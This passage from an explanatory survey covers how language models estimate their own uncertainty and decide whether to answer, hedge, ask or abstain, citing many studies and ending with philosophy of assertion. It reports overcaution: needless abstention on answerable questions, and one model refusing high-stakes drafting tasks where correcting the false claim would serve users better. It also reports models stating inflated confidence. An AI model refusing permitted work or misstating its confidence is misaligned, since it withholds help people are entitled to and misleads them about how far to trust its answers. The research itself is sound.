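Here N is the number of training examples, s is the number of one-off facts divided by N, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, m is 364, so the second term lowers the bound by only about half a percentage point. The third term lowers it by another half a point if N is a billion but by nearly 12 points if N is a million, so the bound is weak for small collections of text.

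The theorem makes the simplifying assumptions that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has one right answer and one way of writing it, and that the answers are random and unrelated to each other. It also assumes that questions come up as often in use as they did in training. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the text contains mistakes or states facts in several ways. They report that later experiments largely support the link between one-off facts and hallucination.

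In this theorem, calibration means only that the total probability a model gives to its more probable responses matches how often such responses occur in the training text. Pretraining brings the two close together, because a model could otherwise improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities up or down. A base model can therefore be calibrated and still make up birthdays. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it may give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365 and then output one of them. That date is almost certainly wrong, but its low probability is a useful sign that it shouldn't be trusted.

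Later training can make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answer is right. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Later training can also teach a model to abstain, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable.

Some errors have causes other than missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate tries. The model processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. A reasoning model that spelled out the word got the correct answer, one. A model can also repeat a misconception that is common in its training text. These errors can be harder to detect than invented facts like birthdays, because the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

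### What makes a confidence score useful

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives each answer a confidence between 0 and 1:

| Confidence | .95 | .9 | .9 | .8 | .7 | .6 | .5 | .4 | .3 | .2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

The average confidence is 0.625 and 60% of the answers are right, so the model is slightly overconfident on average. A developer can use these scores for selective prediction, in which the model answers only when its confidence passes a cut-off. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) applied this to question answering. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right.

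| Cut-off | Questions answered | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% | 60% |
| .55 | 6 | 60% | 83% |
| .75 | 4 | 40% | 75% |
| .85 | 3 | 30% | 100% |

A higher cut-off usually improves accuracy, and it reduces coverage whenever it has any effect. But raising the cut-off from 0.55 to 0.75 lowers accuracy, because the model withholds two right answers but still gives the wrong one it had assigned a confidence of 0.8. The right cut-off depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention.

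Good average calibration doesn't ensure a good ranking. Suppose the model had instead given its four highest confidences to its four wrong answers. Its average confidence would still be 0.625 and its accuracy still 60%, but with a cut-off of 0.75, every answer it gave would be wrong.

Researchers can detect this by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. In the original example, the gap is 0.025 for the six answers above 0.55 and 0.10 for the other four, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.025 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.055. In the rearranged version, it is 0.545.

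Assigning a confidence of 0.6 to all ten answers would reduce the calibration error to zero, but like the forecaster's constant 30%, it would not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a useless one 0.5. In the example, six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.79. Halving every confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the model would become badly underconfident, and a cut-off of 0.75 would stop it from answering at all. A developer could correct the underconfidence by rescaling the confidences using questions with known answers. Ranking matters more when choosing a signal because rescaling can't fix a bad ranking.

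### Where a confidence score can come from

The simplest way to estimate whether an answer is right is to use the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer with almost no extra computation, but the developer needs access to them, and some commercial models don't provide it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that the method is also biased against long answers, because every extra token lowers the product. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens reduces this bias, though little theory justifies it.

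A more serious problem is that an answer's probability depends partly on its wording, so it can be low even when the model is certain of the content. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". If the model is certain of the city but equally likely to use each wording, each answer has a probability of only one third.

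Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In a method called P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model writes several possible answers. It then reads the list, along with its most probable answer, and labels that answer true or false. The confidence score is the probability it gives to the label "true". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes a variant for developers who can't see this probability. They repeat the question and count how often the model chooses "true".

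P(True) works better when the prompt includes solved examples, and Farquhar and colleagues used up to 20. The developer therefore needs questions with known answers, and long questions leave less room for examples. The method also relies on the model to judge its own answer, so a misconception that produced the answer may also make it look true.

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot because it requires only text. But the model generates the percentage like any other text, and learning to predict text doesn't ensure that answers labelled "90%" are right nine times in ten. The developer has to check the percentages on questions with known answers before relying on them. Even if the percentages are reliable, words may serve users better.

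The last of these signals comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and predicts whether the model's answer is right. Building one requires access to the activations and a set of questions for which the developer knows whether the model succeeded. Kadavath and colleagues retrained an entire model to make this prediction, while Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the final activations. This classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset from the test questions. That is a serious weakness, because a warning is most valuable when users ask something unfamiliar.

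### Comparing several answers to the same question

A model that hasn't learned a date may give a different one each time it's asked. A developer can therefore ask the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as a confidence score. This requires only the model's text output, but each extra answer takes more compute.

Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version on four leading models from late 2025, using the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether the answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The researchers published the share of right answers and a net score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. The other figures in the table were calculated from those two, so they are approximate.

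| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Selective accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 72%, 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 53%, 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 51%, 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 55%, 63% |

Generating one extra answer and comparing it with the first removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and one third for Claude. It also removed some right answers, from 3 percentage points for Claude to 13 for Grok. Many of the remaining errors must be cases where the model gave the same wrong answer twice. GPT-5 and Grok still gave a wrong answer on about one question in seven.

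Agreement is easy to count when answers are dates in a fixed format. Full sentences are harder, because two answers can share a meaning but not a single phrase. Farquhar and colleagues solve this with semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. They sample ten answers to a question. A language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. For a question x, the probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers s that express it:

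P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), over all answers s with meaning c

Semantic entropy is then

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x), over all meanings c

If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace P(c | x). Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right form of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. If seven answers out of ten name one form and three name the other, the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61. The entropy is 0 if all ten agree and about 2.30 if all ten differ.

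The researchers tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and maths. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, the same as in the ten-question example. P(True) scored 0.698, ordinary entropy based on exact wordings 0.691, and the probe 0.687. P(True) improved with model size, so it may be more competitive with today's far more capable models.

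Longer texts need an extra step because a model may mention different facts each time it writes a biography. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims with high semantic entropy were more likely to be false. Overall, the method ranked claims better than P(True), which did slightly better only when the system rejected the 20% of claims that looked most doubtful.

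Semantic entropy depends on judging which answers mean the same thing. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and its answers varied between 1998 and 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different meanings and rated the model as uncertain, although the year alone was correct. Whether the difference matters depends on what the asker wants to know, so even measuring confidence takes some pragmatic competence.

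Semantic entropy also can't identify why sampled answers disagree, so an ambiguous question, such as the one about the capital of Georgia, can look like a gap in the model's knowledge. It doesn't catch a misconception that the model repeats in every sample. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and aim only to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

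A cut-off that works on past questions may fail on new ones. Conformal abstention is a way to choose a cut-off that comes with a statistical guarantee. The developer decides on a tolerated error rate α and runs the model on n calibration questions with known answers. In a standard version, they then choose the lowest cut-off for which

(wrong answers above the cut-off + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding one to the top and bottom counts the next question as a wrong answer. In the ten-question example with α at 20%, the developer can accept one wrong answer, because 2/11 is about 18%, but not two, because 3/11 is about 27%. They would set the cut-off just above 0.5, and the model would answer six of the ten questions and get five right. Even with no wrong answers, the left side is 1/11, or about 9%, so a tolerance below that would require more calibration questions.

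Some conformal abstention methods guarantee that the chance of the model answering a new question and getting it wrong is at most α. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes one such method, developed by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues, that uses similarity among sampled answers as the confidence score. But a model that answers 40% of questions and gives wrong answers to 20% of all questions meets this guarantee at α = 20%, even though half of its answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) tries to overcome this limit with a guarantee about the answers a model gives, which is what a user reading one of them would care about.

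The guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new question are equally likely to appear in any order. Maxwise, which stops a model's reasoning when doubts accumulate, makes the same assumption. The assumption fails if a developer calibrates a model on trivia and users then ask it about medicine. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) warns that it also fails if the developer leaves out the calibration questions that the model got wrong.

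Even when the assumption holds, the basic guarantee applies only to the average over all questions. A model could make too many errors on medical questions and still meet the guarantee because it makes very few on geography. The guarantee also depends on how the developer decides that an answer is right. If the standard is loose, incomplete or misleading answers may count as right, and the guarantee won't limit how often they occur.

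If a model is often wrong, it has to abstain often to keep its errors low. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* cites a result by Kotte that gives a minimum. If a model would be wrong on a share μ of all questions, and μ is greater than α, it must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. The formula fits a tolerance for errors among the answers given. To see why, suppose the confidence scores are perfect, so that every abstention removes a wrong answer. If the model abstains on a share a of questions, its remaining error rate is (μ − a)/(1 − a), and this falls to α when a reaches the minimum.

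In the ten-question example, μ is 40%. To keep the error rate among the answers given to 10%, the model must abstain on at least one third of the questions, which rounds up to four. With its actual confidence scores, it has to abstain on seven, because one of its wrong answers has a confidence of 0.8. The three extra abstentions result from imperfect ranking, and all three are on questions the model would have got right.

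### Why a model answers despite signs of doubt

A model may contain usable signals of uncertainty and still answer. Kirichenko and colleagues saw reasoning models express uncertainty in writing and then answer anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, some with supporting passages and some without.

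They started with the model's preferences just before it writes its first token. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", and the researchers treated all others as the start of an answer. They defined the commit-abstain margin as

Δ(x) = score of the top answering token − score of the top abstaining token

A margin of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering. The margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time on average. It was also usually higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.91. The margin therefore carried some information about which questions the models could answer, but they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

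To trace this preference, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every attention head and feed-forward block, the main components in each layer of a language model. They trained the gates to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close them. They identified the important components as those whose gates resisted this pressure, and called them the commit-abstain circuit. The circuit made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model.

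Components that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. Moderately strengthening the answering components lowered needless abstentions from 32.0% to 21.0%, but raised answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 41.8%. Strengthening the abstaining components instead lowered answers to unanswerable questions to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions to 41.5%.

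Strengthening the answering components much more nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but strengthening the abstaining components still left many unsupported answers, even at a thousand times their normal strength. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal to abstain comes late and is often too weak to reverse an earlier lean towards answering.

Removing the answering components made the models answer more often, which complicates this account. Switches from abstaining to answering reached 31.7%, while switches the other way were 3.4%. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These components therefore seem to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, not just push it to answer. This is consistent with the selection method, which picks components by how differently they respond to the two kinds.

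The circuit is useful even if its explanation is incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to use the contributions of 16 to 64 of the circuit's components to decide whether to abstain. The share of correct decisions rose by 12.2 points to 81.4%, and needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. A network that used the same number of randomly chosen components from outside the circuit did much worse. On two new sets of questions, the method beat the models' own preferences for all ten models and for two larger ones, by 6.9 points on average.

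In the same comparison, the circuit-based method had an average AUROC of 0.86 for detecting unanswerable questions. HaMI, a probe that uses a model's full activations, scored 0.84. Semantic entropy scored about 0.53, barely better than chance. It can miss unanswerable questions because a model may give the same unsupported answer ten times in a row. Semantic entropy scored 0.79 in 2024, but Farquhar and colleagues were testing whether it could detect wrong answers, not unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the circuit-based method on wrong answers to answerable questions, so a developer who wants to detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions would probably need both kinds of signal.

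### Checking whether an answer comes from the evidence

A model can also be confident for the wrong reason. Suppose a user supplies a document about Procter & Gamble's products and asks who runs the company. The document doesn't name the chief executive, but the model may give the same name from its training data every time it is asked, even if that name is out of date.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, detect this by using software to replace each person, organization, place and date in the question and documents with an invented one of the same type, while keeping the relations between them the same. If the document names the chief executive, the model should now give the invented replacement. If it doesn't, the model can't answer from memory, because the company is invented.

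The researchers make three such versions, each with different names, and the model answers all of them. They translate any invented names in the answers back to the originals and calculate

score = (versions whose translated answer matches the original answer) / (number of versions)

The system answers only if the score is at least 0.60, so at least two of the three versions must match. In one example, a passage describes the footballer Gareth Bale as a winger for much of his career, and the question is what position he played in his final season. The model answered "winger" all five times. With invented names, it answered "winger" once and replied twice that there was no information. The score was 0.33, so the system abstained.

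The researchers tested the method with GPT-5.1, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small. On FaithEval, a set in which no question has a supported answer, it raised GPT-5.1's abstention rate from 5.1% to 70.1%, and the other two models' rates from under 30% to about 65%. On two sets of mostly answerable questions, the abstention rate never exceeded 2.9%. A rival method, which scores whether the documents contain enough information, gave GPT-5.1 a slightly higher abstention rate on FaithEval, 70.7%, but made it abstain on 49.6% of the questions in one of the mostly answerable sets.

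Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 unanswerable questions on which both agreement among samples and the rival's score favoured answering. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of them, compared with 9% for agreement and 11% for the rival. The last two figures are low largely because the researchers chose questions on which those methods had failed. A fairer comparison is with the methods not used in the selection, the best of which abstained on 31%, still far below Twin Worlds.

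Replacing names with invented ones separated supported answers from unsupported ones better than replacing them with other real names. With invented names, 80.4% of GPT-5.1's translated answers matched the original when the documents supported the answer, compared with 21.5% when they didn't. With real names, the figures were 68.7% and 47.5%, probably because the model also recalled what it had learned about the new names. In a separate check of 200 cases, the system's decisions agreed with people's judgements about whether the evidence was sufficient 83.5% of the time.

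The method requires three more answers for each question, and it suits questions about named people, places and organizations better than maths or instructions. Nguyen and colleagues tested it only in English. The method checks whether an answer follows from the documents, but not whether the documents are true. If a document clearly names the wrong person as chief executive, the model can track the invented names perfectly and still give a wrong answer with a score of 1.

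## Choosing between answering, hedging, asking and declining

A model that has understood a question and estimated its chance of being right still has to choose a reply. Suppose it is 60% sure that a museum is open on Mondays. Someone who lives across the road and is just curious would probably like a plain answer. A teacher about to book a coach for forty pupils needs to hear that the model isn't certain. The model's confidence is the same in both cases, but a wrong answer would cause the teacher far more trouble.

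### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold. It is 0 when errors carry no penalty, so the model should always guess. It rises to 50% when L is 1, 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. At L = 9, one error cancels nine right answers, so a model that is right 90% of the time only breaks even.

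The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow set it out in a 1970 paper on recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it, and Kalai and colleagues cite him for the idea of penalizing errors. Their 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a threshold t as t/(1 − t), which is 3 when t is 0.75, but it mistakenly prints 2, the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.

Other researchers score the same decision differently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so the expected score for answering is p − τ. At a threshold of τ = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

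According to the same paper, such a rule gives a model an incentive but not its true chance of being right. Suppose a model estimates that chance at 80% when the true figure is 60%. At L = 3, answering gains 0.2 points on average by the model's estimate but actually loses 0.6.

### Four replies at the same confidence

The threshold covers only answering and abstaining. To include hedging and asking, we need to assign values to those replies too. The values in this example are invented, and the model's confidence is 60% in every case.

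A plain answer earns 1 if it is right and loses L if it is wrong. A hedged answer, such as "I think so, but check before you go", earns 0.7 if it is right and loses 0.3L if it is wrong. The hedged answer is worth less when right because the user still has to check, but it does less damage when wrong. Declining earns 0.

Now suppose the model is unsure because the question could refer to either of two museums in the city with the same name. Asking which one the user means raises the model's confidence to 95%, but lowers its score by 0.45 for the user's time and patience. If the model then answers plainly, its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05L − 0.45.

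| Reply | L = 0.2 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.52 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| Hedged answer | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.06 | −0.66 |
| Declining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asking, then answering plainly | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

If asking wouldn't help, the plain answer is best at L = 0.2, hedging at L = 1 and L = 3, and declining at L = 9. Hedging becomes better than the plain answer when L reaches about 0.64, and declining becomes better than hedging at 3.5. If asking would settle which museum the user means, it is the best choice at L = 1, 3 and 9. At L = 9, the model does slightly better if it asks and then hedges its final answer, which brings the score to 0.08.

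When little depends on the answer (L = 0.2), asking is slightly worse than answering plainly, so a question isn't worth the interruption. Asking is never worthwhile if the doubt comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, because the model would still be 60% sure after the user replied.

The hedge does well in this example because it reduces the loss more than the gain. If it kept 70% of both, its score would always be 70% of the plain answer's. That would put it below the plain answer whenever answering was worthwhile, and below declining whenever it wasn't. A hedge is therefore most useful when the user can act on the doubt, perhaps by looking at the museum's website before paying for the coach. For a user who can't check and has to decide now, it may be worth little more than a plain answer.

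A model can also save the user a turn by stating an assumption, as in "If you mean the one by the harbour, yes." Models seldom do this. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports 471 attempted answers to questions that didn't specify which person or thing they were about. Of these, 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail before answering, and 52% of the 471 were wrong. Otherwise, the models asked for clarification or answered as if nothing were missing.

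### Working out what is at stake

Users almost never give a value for L, but a model can estimate it by considering how many right answers would make up for one wrong one. A single right answer would more than make up for a wrong answer to the neighbour's question about the museum, but even a hundred might not make up for a wrong answer about whether two medicines are safe together.

The topic is the most obvious clue to whether a user will act on an answer, but it can mislead. A question about a lethal dose may come from a crime novelist, while one about opening hours may come from a teacher who will rely on the answer. The setting can help, since a hospital's internal assistant should assume that someone may act on a dose it gives, while a quiz app can assume that no one will. Phrasing helps too. Someone who asks "Roughly how far is it?" wants an estimate, while someone who asks "I'm about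 to sign, so is this clause enforceable?" will rely on the answer immediately.

Another clue is whether the user could undo a mistake. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, but a deleted archive can't be recovered. It also matters whether the user can check the answer. A programmer can run a suggested line of code to see whether it works, so a wrong suggestion may waste only a minute. A patient may have no way to test a claim about a drug before taking it.

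The clues sometimes conflict. Someone might write, "Just curious, how many of these tablets can you take in a day?" The phrasing suggests that little is at stake, but the topic is one where a mistake could be irreversible. It makes sense to give more weight to the topic and the possible harm, because people often play down their reasons for asking.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) define stakes more formally, adapting a definition from the regulation of medical software. Stakes are high when content reaches a defined audience through a channel with institutional or professional authority, so that people act on it as if someone had vetted it. They are low when there is no such audience or authority. The same sentence about vaccines therefore has high stakes in an official leaflet and low stakes on a personal blog.

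This definition is useful because a model can often apply it to the text of a request. But it leaves out some serious cases, such as a man who asks a chatbot whether his chest pain can wait until morning. A wrong answer could kill him, even though he has no audience and publishes nothing.

### How models respond when the stakes are stated

A model that doesn't adjust its answers to stated stakes probably won't adjust them to unstated ones. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on multiple-choice questions and told them how many points they would win or lose. The questions came from medical licensing exams, MMLU (a broad knowledge test) and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions).

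When a wrong answer lost eight points and a right answer earned one, a model needed to be 89% sure before answering. When a wrong answer lost one point and a right answer earned eight, it needed to be only 11% sure, so even a blind guess among four options was worthwhile. On the science questions with the eight-point penalty, telling the models the stakes raised their average score only from −3.66 to −3.47, on a scale where getting everything right scored 1 and refusing everything scored 0.

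In an extreme version, right answers earned nothing and wrong answers lost a point, so answering could never gain points. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of the science questions. When Wu and colleagues removed the question and offered the same payoffs as a pure gamble, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could evidently act on the payoffs, but failed to do so when they also had to answer a question and judge their own confidence.

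Wu and colleagues then used separate prompts to have the model answer the question, estimate its confidence and decide whether to submit the answer. This raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31, and GPT-4o's from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same steps in a single prompt didn't reliably help. Even with separate prompts, all six models would have scored better on these questions by refusing every one. Separate prompts also lowered scores slightly when the penalty for errors was small.

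Some models' written reasoning shows where the decision went wrong. With 95% confidence and eight points at risk, one response correctly calculated an expected gain of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 and chose to answer. Another response with the same confidence and payoffs skipped the calculation and concluded that the possible loss outweighed the gain.

Newer models have similar trouble. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99% confident. The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, barely changed how often they abstained. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

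Wang and colleagues also used selective prediction to decide for the models when to answer, comparing each model's stated confidence with a cut-off set by the penalty. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.69 to almost exactly zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty but did not use it. This is correct but incomplete. All ten models still scored below zero, so abstaining every time would have been better, and their stated confidence was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with a calibration error of 0.50. When confidence is inflated, a program that applies the right threshold to it will still let many wrong answers through.

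Other results look more encouraging. Four leading models tested by Kalai and colleagues generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that large models abstained more at higher thresholds, though they didn't follow the thresholds closely. GPT-4o, for example, abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

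But a rise in abstention doesn't show that a model is following the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) distinguished between the two in 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a threshold, and some also told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

At a threshold of 75%, that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by less than one percentage point with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The line made the models abstain more without helping them judge when they should. When they had to answer everything, they were right on 35% to 61% of questions, so abstaining on 91% meant withholding many correct answers.

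Moon also checked whether individual decisions were consistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% shouldn't answer it at 90%, unless its confidence has changed. For one version, decisions on up to 40% of questions broke this kind of rule. Moon then told the models the probability that an answer was right and asked them whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

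This result differs from Wu's pure gamble, which models handled well. The models in that experiment were mostly much larger, and the most striking result came from an unwinnable gamble. Comparing 80% with a threshold of 90% takes finer judgement. The two results suggest that models can recognize an obviously bad bet long before they can apply an exact threshold.

The wording of the instructions often matters more than the numbers in them. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), removing cautionary language from the prompt cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA factual questions from 72% to 35%. The models still abstained more often on questions they would have got wrong than on ones they would have got right. The cautious wording therefore affected how often they abstained, but their ability to choose which answers to withhold did not come from it.

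Praise can have a similar effect. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) tested one open model on short maths problems. The model hedged in three or four of 24 runs when the prompt praised caution, and in one of 24 when it praised confident answers. These numbers are too small to support much on their own.

Stating payoffs in a prompt can help when other instructions support them. *I-CALM* (2026) combines stated payoffs, a request for the model's confidence and guidance on how the model should behave. Without the payoffs or the guidance, the model gave less reliable answers. Without the request for confidence, it abstained too broadly. According to Moon, the reward for abstaining had far more influence in these experiments than the penalty for errors. Moon suggests that models respond much more to whether abstaining is rewarded than to the size of the reward.

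### How models respond when the stakes are implied

In ordinary use, a model has to detect the stakes before it can respond to them. Luo and colleagues tested this by giving five leading models documents that supported wrong answers to exam questions. The 86 questions covered health, psychology and economics, and every model had answered each one correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, another model wrote the document, along with a low-stakes task, such as updating personal notes, and a high-stakes one, such as drafting an official leaflet.

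The researchers expected a careful model to carry out the task as requested less often, and point out the false claim more often, when the stakes were high. They expected a similar difference for health compared with economics, and for more formal documents compared with casual posts. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B came closest to this pattern, but no model matched it in every comparison.

The models were also cautious in different ways. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others. For someone who needs a leaflet, a corrected one is more useful than a refusal. The researchers' expectation partly counts compliance as a failure of caution, so it undervalues a model that complies and corrects the error.

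*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. This is the wrong response to high stakes, because a frightened patient might get less information about risk than a curious student, despite having more use for it.

*ContextAdapt* (2026) covers professional dilemmas instead of factual questions. Models behaved about the same whether the prompt named the professional setting or they had to infer it, which suggests that recognizing the setting wasn't the main difficulty. When the stakes were higher, appropriate responses rose from 83.4% to 93.7% overall, but fell from 95.9% to 81.0% in cases about confidentiality. The models seemed more willing to disclose information when the situation looked serious.

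Models also differ in whether they ask questions before giving advice. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) used 100 questions about decisions such as leaving a partner, having children and investing an inheritance. GPT-4o asked no questions in 42% of its replies. DeepSeek's chat model asked six or more in 61% of its replies, and o4-mini did so in 51%. The models asked more questions when the situation was less clear-cut.

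This is roughly the right pattern, since a model can't advise someone on whether to quit a job without information about their savings. Six questions at once may still be too many. If each one takes the user some effort to answer, a model should ask only the one or two that could change its advice.

Cahyono and Subramanian also looked for a representation of stakes inside Qwen2.5-7B. They averaged the model's internal activations over 50 high-stakes prompts, subtracted the average over 50 low-stakes ones, and added the difference to the activations while the model was answering. They report that this made replies more cautious. In their example, however, the user asks whether to take a walk or stretch, and the altered model replies with advice about buying a laptop. The intervention may have added words associated with serious decisions without making the model better at judging when caution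 was appropriate.

### Whether stakes change what one may assert

Philosophers disagree about whether high stakes make a plain assertion improper or only unwise. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that you should assert something only if you know it. In one of his arguments, you hold one of a million lottery tickets, and a friend who hasn't seen the result tells you flatly that your ticket has lost. She is almost certainly right, but you could fairly object that she doesn't know that.

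Under the threshold rule, however, a probability of 99.9999% is enough for your friend to say flatly that your ticket has lost, unless an error would do about a million times as much harm as a right answer would do good. On Williamson's view, no probability short of knowledge is enough, so she should say that your ticket has almost certainly lost. She gives up nothing by saying this, and you learn what her evidence is, which suggests that a threshold shouldn't be the only test for a plain answer.

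Jason Stanley argues in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) that knowledge itself depends on the stakes. He builds on a well-known pair of cases in which Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a recent Saturday, so on Friday she decides to pay in a cheque the next day instead of queuing. If nothing depends on when she pays it in, she seems to know that the bank will be open. If a closed bank would make her miss an important payment, she seems not to know, although her memory is just as good.

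If Stanley and Williamson are both right, Hannah can lose the right to say "The bank will be open" when the stakes rise. But Williamson rejects Stanley's account of knowledge. A critic of Stanley can say that Hannah knows the bank will be open whether the stakes are low or high, and that high stakes only make it prudent to check. On this view, the norm of assertion stays the same.

Experiments have not settled whether stakes affect what people count as knowledge. In a large international survey published in 2019, David Rose and colleagues found that stakes made little difference to whether people said that someone in a bank case knew the bank would be open. Ángel Pinillos had earlier found an effect by instead asking how many times a student needed to proofread an essay before he knew it had no typos. Participants gave higher numbers when a good grade depended on the essay having no typos.

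Others reject the knowledge norm altogether. Jennifer Lackey argues that an assertion only has to be reasonable for the speaker to believe, even if the speaker doesn't believe it. In her example, a teacher who rejects evolution teaches it accurately because she recognizes that the evidence supports it. Lackey's view is easier to apply to language models than Williamson's because it doesn't require us to decide whether a model has beliefs or knowledge.

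Grice's maxims are compatible with both sides. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) reads them as requiring the strength of a claim to match the speaker's evidence. On that reading, the curious neighbour and the teacher should get the same hedge about the museum. But Grice asks for "adequate" evidence, and evidence adequate for the neighbour's idle curiosity may not be adequate for the teacher to book a coach.

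For most practical purposes, a hedge avoids the dispute. However high the stakes, Hannah knows enough to say, "It was open a couple of Saturdays ago, but I'd check." All these philosophers could accept that answer, including those who think she may also make the plain claim. How important it is for her to add the warning then depends on the stakes.

### What developers tell their models

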